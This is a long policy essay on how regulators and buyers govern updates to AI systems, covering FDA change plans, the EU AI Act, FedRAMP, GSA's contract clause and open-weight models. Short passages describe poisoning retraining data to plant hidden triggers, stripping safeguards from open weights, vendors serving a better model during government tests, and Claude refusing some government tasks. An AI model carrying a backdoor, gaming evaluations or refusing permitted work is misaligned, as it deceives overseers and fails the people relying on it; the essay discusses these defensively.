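Few makers have used the scheme. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked at AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

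Part of the gap has less troubling explanations. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, two years into the three-year period, and some makers may not intend to retrain their devices. But the low figure is still a problem for the argument that learning systems must keep changing, since it suggests that most makers of medical AI are content to sell a product that doesn't change, or to apply again when they change it. The count also can't show whether devices with plans perform better than those without them.

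At least one maker has used its plan to update a product. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and the protocol required it to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. The method should work this way, but this is a single case.

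### The EU exemption

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption but specifies much less about what a plan must contain. Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Schnurr gives the example of a system that learns from its users' feedback and adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

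A system that learns only when its provider retrains it may fall outside the wording of Article 43(4). This probably makes little difference, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider planned.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider could write several pages on each change, with test data and pass marks, or just say that it will retrain the model on recent data and keep accuracy at an acceptable level. The FDA would probably reject the second plan. If an EU provider assesses itself, nobody outside the company has to read the plan before the product goes on sale.

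Neither scheme fully solves the problem of linked systems. In Schnurr's hospital, a planned update to one vendor's risk score disrupted another vendor's alarm. The FDA expects the impact assessment to cover the other functions of the same device, but it doesn't ask the maker to test every product a hospital might connect to the device. The maker must tell users about the update, though, so the hospital would at least know when to check the alarm.

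### FedRAMP

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Like the FDA, it starts with an assessment, but it doesn't then approve a list of future changes. A service keeps its authorisation as long as its provider scans for vulnerabilities, undergoes annual assessments, tracks unresolved weaknesses and reports incidents. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* describes these requirements in detail.

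FedRAMP used to require providers to request permission for significant changes. In February 2026, it announced in *Delivering Significant Change* that they could give notice instead. It called the old requirement one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate versions of their services for government. This is evidence that some companies found advance permission so burdensome that they preferred to maintain a second product.

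The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes as follows.

| Type of change | Example | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Routine patching of software | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customer data | Notice at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days after finishing and after verifying the change |
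| Certification class change | Moving the service to another certification class | New assessment |

Providers can already adopt these rules, and services that hold a certification must follow them from January 2027, subject to grace periods. The provider classifies each change and keeps records that FedRAMP can audit. In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change immediately and complete the notices and assessment afterwards, so it doesn't have to delay an urgent patch to keep its system approved.

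FedRAMP can also require a provider to seek approval in advance as part of a formal corrective action plan. A provider can therefore lose the freedom to make changes without prior approval through poor conduct, while its service keeps running. An AI regulator could copy this penalty, which is much easier to use than a threat to shut down a hospital's triage assistant.

The categories fit AI poorly because FedRAMP designed them around security and data handling. Suppose an agency's cloud provider adds a new model that summarises medical records less accurately than the existing models but handles the data the same way. This would probably be an adaptive change, and the agency might hear about it two weeks later. Agencies that care about answer quality need their own tests or contract terms.

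### General-purpose models

A change plan suits the intensive care alarm because the alarm has one job and two numbers largely measure its performance. The model behind a general chatbot has thousands of uses. An update that makes it better at writing code may make its medical advice worse, and its provider can't list every use it would need to check. Schnurr adds that if a provider gives such a system tools and the ability to plan, the system might take part in high-risk work, such as recruitment, that no one deployed it to do. A plan that relies on a fixed intended purpose can't set limits for such a system.

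A company that builds a narrow product on a general-purpose model is in a better position. The triage vendor can say what any replacement model must do, even though it can't yet describe the model itself. Its plan might allow a new model only if it misses no more than 2% of the urgent cases in a fresh set of 5,000 notes and does no worse than the original for children or for people who speak little English.

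The FDA probably would not accept this under its current guidance. If retraining changes a model's architecture, the agency wants a reason for each specific change, and the triage vendor can't give reasons for decisions another company made. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise cautions that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement".

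Rejecting an update is also harder when someone else hosts the model. Under an FDA plan, a maker that rejects an update keeps selling the old version. The triage vendor can do that only while its supplier keeps the old model running. If the supplier has retired the old model and the replacement fails the test, the vendor must break its plan or withdraw the product. Any such plan should therefore come with a contract that keeps the old model available, or with a second supplier whose model has already passed the test.

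The FDA is considering these problems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can produce text and other open-ended output. The agency's earlier work on AI was mostly about systems that make predictions, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The new paper directly addresses updates that a developer makes to a device's underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options, which range from a note in the device maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change, and include predetermined plans.

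The paper is far from being a rule. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public and notes that some of the ideas for control after release may need new legal powers. One group of questions concerns master files for foundation models, which would let a model's developer give the FDA confidential information that device makers could rely on in their applications. This would help the agency understand the model, but the triage vendor would still be exposed to the developer's updates unless the developer also promised to follow a change plan.

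### Plans that are too broad

Makers have a reason to draft their plans as broadly as they can. A plan "to retrain the model in order to improve performance" would cover almost any later version, and the maker could say that the authority had already agreed to it.

The FDA discourages overly broad plans by requiring a test for each change, so a wider set of changes needs more testing. The agency must find that the device will remain safe and effective with every listed change, or remain substantially equivalent to an older device. If it isn't satisfied with the plan, it can authorise the device without one. The maker can then sell the device but must apply again for each significant change. This is a good safeguard when a sceptical reviewer reads the plan, but a much weaker one when an EU provider reviews its own. The European Commission could strengthen it for those providers by requiring,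 in its guidelines, a named change, a test and a pass mark for every exemption. A plan is too broad if the maker can't describe a plausible update that it would reject, so a reviewer could also ask for an example.

Outsiders often can't judge this. Dabek and colleagues examined 43 plans and found that 72% reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. A hospital that buys a device whose plan didn't report all four may know that the device can change but not how.

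Even a narrow plan can let tampering through. An attacker who poisoned the data for one of the alarm's yearly retrainings could plant a hidden trigger, and the new version might still meet every pass mark. Frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances, so a maker that wants to update often should also have to show where each new batch of data came from and who could alter it.

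## The case for notice and reporting duties instead of approval

Change plans work poorly for general-purpose models. Supporters of notice and reporting duties would drop both the plan and the approval requirement, and penalise developers that hide changes or serious incidents.

The most common argument for notice and reporting duties is speed. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and announced a year later that it would retire the model on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after its release. If an authority had needed six months to approve the model, the wait would have taken up nearly half of that time. The software around a model changes even faster. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT, the trade group for small software companies, describes systems in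 which people update components several times a day and automated tools adjust them several times an hour.

Developers also know far more about their models than any regulator does, because they have the weights, the training records and unpublished test results. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new version would mostly be reading the developer's own results, so approval may add less than it seems to. A reporting duty puts the same evidence on record and makes lying about it risky.

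These arguments are strong for a general chatbot but weaker for a triage assistant, because an authority can say what a triage assistant must get right. The developer knows the most about a new version, but it also has the strongest wish to release it. Reporting duties are therefore only worth having if they make the company disclose facts it would rather keep to itself.

### Rules for frontier developers

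California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a developer releases a new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

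The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. In effect, each developer sets its own threshold, though anyone can read it and the state can fine a developer that ignores its framework.

SB 53 deals with tampering only narrowly. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. But if someone alters a model's weights, the developer must report it as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or injury. An attacker could plant a hidden trigger in the model behind the triage assistant, and that rule would not require a report until a patient was hurt.

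New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian law. The main difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require them. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could compare the changes the developer made with those it reported. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and a yearly audit of models that last fourteen months may come too late to help the customers of a particular version.

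All three laws are mainly about catastrophes. They probably would not require a report of an update that made the triage assistant miss more strokes. The hospital probably would not have to report its own fine-tuning either, because the duties fall on the company that trained the model. None of the laws requires a state official to approve a new version before its release.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers more kinds of change. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. A company that signs gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if the explanation no longer holds, for instance because further training, new tools or more computing power per answer changed what the model can do. If the company made the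 change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

This reporting duty comes close to the self-assessment that most high-risk systems need after a substantial modification. It also covers changes that don't alter the weights, such as giving a model access to a new tool. But the company judges its own explanation, and the full report goes to the AI Office, so a hospital that depends on the model may never see it.

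The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, and will largely determine whether the audits matter for modified models. Good standards would give auditors a record of every change to a released model and let them check that customers get the version the developer tested.

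### The General Services Administration's clause

A buyer can demand more than these laws require. The most detailed terms are in GSA's contract clause on language models. After earlier versions in March and June 2026, GSA issued the final text in late September as a "class deviation", which changes its buying rules without formal rulemaking. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It took effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking is to follow, but GSA has given no dates.

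The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The account below shows how its terms relevant to system changes developed. It draws on the March draft itself (GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026), Jenner & Block on the June draft, and Zava and Will on the final text.

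| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of planned changes | 30 days before changes to the disclosed AI systems or to a service provider | 30 days before any planned material change | Apparently dropped |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of identifying one | Within 7 days, or as soon as practicable if the change was unplanned or due to a security emergency | Within 7 days of identifying one |
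| Government tests | At any time, on undisclosed benchmarks | The same, with disclosure if the government penalises a contractor for bias | Automated tests on factors the government chooses |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Costs of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
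| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

GSA seems to have dropped the 30-day notice, since neither Will nor Zava mentions one in describing the final clause. If so, buyers lose the only general warning they would have had before a change.

The seven-day notice remains, but it comes after the change. It covers a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the system less accurate or truthful. The contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and any harm it found. Suppose a federal hospital uses the triage assistant, and the contractor switches models on 1 March. On 20 May the contractor discovers that the new model misses more strokes. Its notice is due on 27 May, more than twelve weeks after the first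 patients were exposed. A contractor that never looked for missed strokes might owe no notice, so the rule slightly favours contractors that don't test. GSA could fix this by requiring a short set of tests after each change of model.

The most useful term is side-by-side access. Before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions together for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. This term was in the March draft and remains in the final clause. The hospital could run its 5,000 old notes through both models and report any problems while the old one was still available. It would need to have the notes and agreed answers ready, since, as Zava points out, the window is of little use to a buyer without its own tests.

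A large exception applies when another company controls the retirement date. The contractor then only has to pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and make best efforts to offer the successor once it becomes available. Many vendors build on another company's model, so the exception may usually apply to their customers.

The government can also test the system in the form its staff use. This matters because a vendor could otherwise provide a separate connection for testing, with a better model behind it. If a system records which model handled each request, the contractor must make a summary of those records available, so an agency may be able to see for itself that its requests have started going to a different model.

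The final clause has harsher suspension terms than the drafts but milder financial remedies. The government no longer has to point to a performance problem before it suspends a system, which would help an agency that suspected tampering but couldn't yet prove it. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

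### The four roles, and why GSA dropped them

The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists with their definitions. For the triage assistant they would work like this:

- The LLM developer trained the underlying model.
- The LLM system operator hosts it in the cloud and keeps it running.
- The LLM system integrator wrote the system prompt, set the guardrails and connected the hospital's protocols.
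- The LLM service provider sells the finished assistant to the hospital.

Each role had its own duties, and the contractor had to get a signed statement from every company involved that it was meeting its duties, according to another Wiley alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). This arrangement was sensible for integrity because nearly every part of an AI system that can change had a company assigned to it.

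The final clause has no such roles. Contractors pass its duties down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model, and a company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia had asked for a similar rule over the summer, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

That principle is right for privacy but not for integrity, because a developer whose weights run on another company's servers may never see a nurse's notes, yet its next version can change the answers to all of them. In June, GSA asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, where changes could "covertly affect" outputs or decisions while the contracting company stayed the same. Under the final text, the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it only has to make best efforts to vet its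 subcontractors, and it may have no way of learning what the developer changed.

### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them critical. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major complaints. These companies sell to the government or hope to, so they have an interest in lighter duties, but several of their points are good.

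The software industry's fullest case is in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that cloud services change continuously, so giving each contracting officer 30 days' written notice before every material change would force companies to build a separate product for the government. It added that a vendor that discovered a vulnerability might have to wait a month to fix it.

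BSA is right about patches, but an exception for emergencies, with notice afterwards, would deal with them. FedRAMP already has such an exception for cloud services, and BSA itself proposed one. BSA's complaint about ordinary changes is less convincing for new models. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring Sonnet 4.5, so at least one leading company already gives its commercial customers twice the notice GSA asked for. BSA also suggested letting companies give notice through their normal release notes, which GSA could accept for most changes if the notes do list changes to the model.

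ACT objected to the definition of a material change, which in the June draft included any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. Any change to software could do that. ACT gave the example of a failure that began when someone changed the text of a message to users, and warned that contractors would have to collect and report hundreds or thousands of changes. This objection seems correct, because an agency that received thousands of notices would soon stop reading them. The seven-day notice avoids the problem because it depends on what a change did to the system's behaviour. But if rewording a message can make a system fail, a contractor's belief that a change is minor is weak evidence until somebody has tested the change.

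Many commenters complained that contractors can't bind the companies above them. A small firm that builds on a large developer's model has little power to dictate terms, and a developer that publishes its weights for free may have no contract with the firm. PSC, an association of government contractors, called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable (PSC 2026). BSA pointed out that a recent defence law will stop the Pentagon from imposing such clauses on commercial subcontractors unless the clauses are on an official list. The Pentagon buys a great deal through GSA's contracts, so a vendor might have to give notice to one agency when another could not require it.

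A small contractor can't reasonably guarantee what a large developer will do, but it does choose which model to build on. GSA could require it to use a developer that commits to giving notice of changes. If the contractor runs downloaded weights, GSA could instead require it to keep a fixed copy and test any replacement. This case is easier because the developer can't change the contractor's copy.

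The objection to secret tests is the most serious. Under the June draft, a contractor that failed a secret test for political bias could lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system. BSA wanted public benchmarks and advance notice of each test. ACT feared that a new administration, or an official annoyed by a negotiation, could change the standard and end a contract. It cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that the risk was real.

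Some secrecy about the tests is necessary. ACT accepts that companies could build a model to pass a test they had seen, and a company that knew the date could send that day's requests to a better version. But only the questions need to be secret. ACT proposed that the contract describe in general terms what the government will measure, that the government not change this later, and that contractors get a fixed time to correct failures. These terms would protect contractors without revealing the questions, and the fixed correction time matters more now that the government can suspend a system at any time.

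GSA responded to much of this by narrowing the clause to AI that the government is buying and replacing most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards factual answers. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that reactions included some relief and some continuing worry about how the clause will work in practice.

### Whether notice amounts to an integrity condition

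Breaking SB 53 doesn't put a developer's permission to operate at risk, so the law is not an integrity condition. A large developer that releases a substantially modified model and publishes nothing can be fined up to $1 million, but it may keep offering the model. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Enforcement may prove tougher than the size of the fine suggests. Crowell & Moring report that New York's attorney general has set up a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Even so, both laws penalize developers for failing to disclose a change, without revoking their permission to operate.

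The EU's Code comes closer, because the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market. Although signing the Code is voluntary, a report of a change could therefore start a review that ends with the model's withdrawal.

The GSA clause is closer still, because the agency learns of some changes, can test the system and can stop using it the same day. This is a weak integrity condition that allows every change until the buyer objects. Compared with version approval, it moves the work from the seller to the buyer. An agency with good tests and staff to run them might be as safe as under an approval scheme, and it would get new models sooner. A small agency with neither would mostly rely on its vendor to notice and disclose problems.

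Notice is weakest against tampering, because a contractor can't report a change it doesn't know about and an attacker won't report one. The government's tests might reveal sabotage, but they would probably miss a hidden trigger. Telling a customer about a flaw also doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

A buyer could strengthen the arrangement and still let the vendor update as often as it liked without approval. The contract could require the vendor to log every change to the model, its prompts and its filters, and to let an auditor read the log. Any change missing from the log would count as unauthorised and would suspend the vendor's permission until the vendor had explained the change and the buyer had repeated its tests.

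## The case that permission cannot be withdrawn once weights are public

Version approval, change plans and notice duties all depend on someone being able to stop a system that breaks the rules. Nobody can stop every copy of a model once its weights are public.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues start from the problem that a developer can publish a closed model at any time but can never withdraw it afterwards. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Because Z.AI has an interest in open release, its concessions about the risks are more credible than a competitor's would be.

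### Copies, patches and licences

Suppose 300 hospitals have downloaded the model behind the triage assistant, and a researcher finds the phrase that makes it disregard chest pain. If the developer hosted the model, it could install a fix for all 300 at once, but with an open-weight model it can only publish new weights and hope that the hospitals switch. Some hospitals won't hear about the fix. Others have fine-tuned the old weights and would have to repeat that work and test the result. Attackers who read the announcement will also know what to try on the copies that nobody has patched.

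Some people also remove a model's safeguards on purpose. Tse and colleagues point out that most users don't need the skill to do this, because one capable team can publish the altered model for everyone else. The largest models are a partial exception, since running or fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But open models can be highly capable. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

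A developer could try to enforce an integrity condition through its licence. Meta's Llama licences, for example, let the company end a user's rights after a breach and require the user to delete the model. But OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants copyright permission irrevocably, so OpenAI could not end a hospital's licence for failing to install a patch.

Even if a licence does end, the user's copy of the weights keeps working. If the user keeps running it, the developer has to find them and sue, perhaps in another country, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights at all. A hospital would probably delete the model once told that its licence had ended, but a gang using it to write phishing emails would not, and the developer is unlikely to know how to contact the gang.

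### Tracing modified copies

A developer that can't recall copies of its model can still try to identify them. One method compares an unknown model's weights with those of known models to infer which one it descends from. Another hides a watermark in the weights that is meant to survive later changes. A developer can also train the model to carry a fingerprint, such as an odd answer to a secret question, and then put that question to a chatbot it suspects of running a copy. Researchers have proposed combining such methods into a searchable atlas of public models.

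This would help a repository such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. If someone discovered a hidden trigger in a popular model, the repository could look for models derived from it, including those whose pages don't mention their origin, and warn the people who had downloaded them.

Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both the ancestry methods and the watermarks with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators work out afterwards which model someone used. Comparing weights also requires access to them, which an investigator won't have if the altered copy runs on a private server. A match shows only where a model came from. The hospital's sprained-ankle version and a version with its safeguards removed would both trace back to the same original, so someone would still have to test them to tell which was dangerous.

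### Why the main safeguards come before release

People who hold this view want the important decisions made before release, because a developer loses most of its control once the model is out. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Release options |
|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
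| Yellow: tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, limit access to specific uses, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red: unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework relies on measures by others, such as platforms and the people defending against an attack.

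To place a model in a zone, the developer has to test what other people could turn it into. The developer fine-tunes the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, as an attacker would, and compares the result with tools that anyone can already get. A filter that blocks dangerous answers offers little protection once the weights are public, because a user can delete it. The same weights might therefore be acceptable behind a hosted service but too dangerous to publish.

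The most durable safeguard may be to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. This protection is incomplete, because a user can still give the model a dangerous document to work from. Developers are also trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but they have not yet had robust success.

Z.AI says it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order makes sense because Z.AI could still withdraw the model during the early stages. But Z.AI decided for itself when the model was ready, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

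The case for settling everything before release is much stronger for weapons risks than for hospital risks. A developer can test whether its model gives useful help with a pathogen and keep the weights private if it does, but it can't test how well the model will triage patients in 2029. Someone must keep checking for risks like that after release, and a regulator has to determine whom it can require to do so.

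### Who can still be bound

Most people who depend on an AI system get it through an organisation that a regulator can find, such as a hospital. The regulator could let a hospital use an open-weight triage model only if the weights match an approved version and the hospital installs urgent patches within, say, fourteen days. If the hospital fails to meet either condition, the model will still run, but the hospital will no longer be allowed to use it on patients, just as an inspector can ban the use of an old X-ray machine that still works.

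Regulators can reach several other organisations too.

| Organisation | What it could do about a flawed open-weight model | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Remove the model and its known descendants, and warn users | Copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere |
| Company that hosts open models for customers | Replace the model for all its customers at once | Copies on the customers' own machines |
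| Cloud service that rents out computers | Suspend a customer that refuses to stop | Models running on private hardware |
| Regulated deployer, such as a hospital or bank | Stop using the model or install the patch | Use by anyone without a licence to lose |

Tse and colleagues say the main remaining ways to control a model are through distribution platforms and downstream deployers. But they note that when someone modifies a model and uploads the result to a platform, the original's use restrictions often don't carry over. A cloud service may not know which model a customer is running, and would have to look into the customer's affairs to find out.

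This reply is convincing for any organisation with a licence, a contract or a reputation to lose, which covers nearly every case in which patients or job applicants depend on the system, but it hardly applies to criminals. An integrity condition for open-weight models should therefore apply to particular uses, such as triage, while the question of whether copies should exist at all should be settled before release. A regulator could enforce the condition even if the developer had gone out of business.

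### Withdrawing a system that one company runs

Withdrawal is far easier when a single company operates every copy. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck and trapped her. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and carry passengers in them, effective immediately.

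The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds for the suspension, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the department accused Cruise of failing to disclose full details of a collision, while Cruise said it had shared its video promptly. The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to meet the department's conditions to get its permits back, but it could still test cars with a safety driver.

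Cruise soon halted its driverless service across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. It could do this because it controlled the whole fleet. The business never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

The cars were running the software Cruise intended, so an integrity condition would not have stopped them. The department could act because its rules also covered how the cars performed and whether the company told the truth.

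The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A provider could comply for a hosted model by refusing requests from Europe, but if the model's weights were public, it could only stop offering them and could not recall the copies already on European computers.

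A developer that hosts its model can act faster than any regulator because it can close a customer's account without going to court. This works well against careless customers, who need the service, but less well against determined ones, who can open another account or switch to an open-weight model. Closing an account can also hurt bystanders. If the developer closed the triage vendor's account over one hospital's breach, every other hospital using the assistant would lose it too.

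### When the provider's control is the risk

A provider that can patch or withdraw a model can also use that power against its customer. The Pentagon made this argument about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon argued in court that the company might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views.

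Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk rested partly on a 2018 procurement law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, integrity or operation to deny or disrupt its use. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A disagreement over the use of Claude in a military operation had also left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Judge Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

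The judges disagreed about whether motive matters. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intent. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and calls the precedent troubling for defence contractors.

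A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation. That designation rested on a different law, which requires an "adversary", and the judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that once Claude is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can't see the prompts either, so it has no technical way to enforce its usage policy there. It can't patch a deployed model, so it has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Department test before anyone uses it.

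The order also weakens one of the appeals court's examples. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

These facts don't fully resolve the Pentagon's worry. Anthropic has no switch inside the Department's systems, but it decides what goes into the next model. The Department relied on it for regular updates, as the appeals court noted in an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A restriction trained into a model before delivery remains afterwards. Tests can find some of these restrictions, though probably not all.

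The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling also concerns national security, where courts defer heavily to the government. But any buyer faces the same trade-off. If a provider can fix a hospital's triage assistant overnight, the hospital must trust the provider not to make it worse. The hospital could avoid unwanted updates by keeping its own copy that the provider can't change, but then the provider couldn't force a patch on it or cut it off. In that respect, a closed model on a customer's own servers is much like a downloaded one, except that fewer people have it.

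### The costs of sudden withdrawal

The same dispute is a rare example of many organisations losing an AI system at once. On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how several responded. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, an AI service for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The following Monday, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, they would have done this before losing the system. The agency that oversees US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

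The Department of War called the risk unacceptable but gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. It presumably thought that stopping immediately would be worse than continuing to run a system it said it couldn't trust.

Anthropic gave evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the designation, it described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court's account doesn't measure how much work the agencies lost, and it leaves out harm to customers, which in a hospital would include harm to patients.

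Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 urgent cases a month. Nurses working alone fail to recognise 40 of them as urgent, and nurses using the approved assistant miss 20. After a bad update to the assistant, they miss 30.

| What the hospital does | Urgent cases missed per month |
|---|---|
| Restores the approved version | 20 |
| Keeps the flawed version | 30 |
| Switches the assistant off | 40 |

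Switching off the assistant is the worst choice here, even though the update made it less safe. A regulator should therefore compare a flawed system with whatever will replace it the same day. The regulator could also restrict the system without switching it off, as California did when it let Cruise keep testing with safety drivers. Here, that might mean the nurse decides first and sees the assistant's rating only afterwards.

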